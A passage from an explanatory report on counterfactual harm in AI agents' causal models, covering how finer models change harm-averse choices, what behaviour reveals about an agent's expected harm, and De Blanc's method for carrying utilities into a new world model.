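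An agent with the fine model also has a reason to look for a test that identifies the types, while an agent with the coarse model would see no use for one. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that revise their causal beliefs after acting and value an action partly for what they will learn from it. Here a perfect test would be worth 0.1 to an agent with λ = 0 and 0.2 to one with λ = 1 or more.

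A non-negative λ affects the agent's choices only when the agent is uncertain what an action would do to the individual patient. If the agent knew each action's effect on each patient, it would choose the best action for each one. That action is at least as good as the default, so it does no harm and incurs no penalty.

Adding detail to a causal model can make a harm-averse agent more willing to act. In the earlier case where the drug raises everyone's utility by 0.1, a model that draws the patient's type separately for each option gives an expected harm of 0.125, so an agent with λ above 0.8 refuses to treat. A finer model that keeps each patient's type fixed across options gives an expected harm of 0, so the same agent treats everyone.

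### Harm in the agent's own model

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* treats an agent as if it acted on an internal causal model, without claiming that it literally contains one. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from this model, and the harm it expects to do is the counterfactual harm in the same model. An agent with the coarse model of the two patient types therefore expects no harm from a drug that leaves half of patients worse off.

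The paper first assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision in the environment where we observe it. For outcomes that are either good or bad, we can then put limits on the harm the agent expects. With recovery rates of 80% and 50%, the limits are again 0 and 0.2. The paper's formula gives 0.3 to 0.5, the range for the share of patients who would recover either way, so it doesn't match the paper's definition of harm. If the agent's beliefs about the two recovery rates could each be wrong by 0.05, the upper limit would rise to 0.25.

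We can be sure that a grounded agent expects to do harm if its decision lowers the recovery rate. We can learn much less about whether it expects to be fair. The paper defines a fairness gap as the change in a person's expected utility if a protected attribute, such as their gender, had been different. Anything the agent does is compatible with both a gap of zero and a large one.

An agent's behaviour in one environment may not reveal what it will do in another. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and two internal models fit all the observations. If every patient then receives a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the treatments' success rates become 20% and 80% in one model, and 80% and 40% in the other. The AI's best choice therefore depends on which model it has.

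Watching the agent in more environments would narrow down the causal models it could have, but we still could not tell how much harm it expected. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt under which the behavior of an agent that responds well to a wide range of interventions determines an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem's measure of how well the agent responds is expected utility, which is the same in both models of patient S, so even an agent that always made the best choice could have either model.

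*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that maximises V reveals slightly more. If it refuses a treatment with a gain of 0.3, λ times the expected harm must be at least 0.3. If we know λ is 2, we can infer that the agent expects a harm of at least 0.15. If we don't know λ, we can't distinguish a strong aversion to a small harm from a weak aversion to a large one. When an agent stops giving the drug to the two types of patient, we can't tell from its behaviour whether someone raised λ or its model improved.

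### Carrying a utility function into a new model

So far, the finer model has come with its own utilities. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) asks what an agent should do when it replaces its model of the world but its goal still refers to states of the old model. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

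De Blanc's method uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so one new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states s′ that it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′)

The method chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model reproduces the other's behavior as closely as possible. For each action, if we translate a state into the other model, predict one step there and translate back, the result should be close to the original model's own prediction. The two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match.

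De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and matched the new middle position with each of the two old middle positions about half the time. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which seems sensible.

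De Blanc's method ensures only some of the conditions under which harm is the same in both models, and De Blanc did not design it for counterfactual harm.

| Condition | Does the method secure it? |
|---|---|
| The action and the default have counterparts | Yes, because the set of actions stays the same |
| The compatibility equation holds in every context | No, it only seeks a close match between probabilities |
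| Utility depends only on the coarse outcome | Yes, if each new state maps to a single old one |
| Coarse contexts have the right probabilities | No, it does not match the contexts that fix what each action would lead to |

The second condition can fail in the corridor. Suppose the agent is in the new middle position and its default is to step right, but it steps left. In the new model, neither step reaches the end, so the harm is 0. If we translate the position into the old model, there is about a 50% chance that stepping right would have reached the end, so the expected harm is about 0.5.

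Suppose an old model has one state for "treated patient", with a utility of 0.6, and the new model divides it by patient type. The natural map gives both new states a utility of 0.6, so the third condition holds and the agent goes on giving the drug at any λ. A designer should worry about this, since the judgment that the drug is harmless survives only because the agent has carried over a utility that ignores what it has just learned.

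De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it works only for models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's possible actions never change, so it can't handle a new option such as the autonomous car's alert to its driver.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead proposes that designers specify the objects they care about and that the agent find matching objects in the model it learns. For two agents that make the same predictions, *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. That function could map between their models without a search, but models that make the same predictions can still imply different judgments of counterfactual harm.

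*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) breaks a utility function into local terms, each linking a variable to its direct effects. When an intervention changes the causal graph, the agent revises only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed. If an agent discovered that a drug had a side effect, it could use an approach like this to identify which of its values to reconsider, though someone would still have to decide how bad the side effect was.
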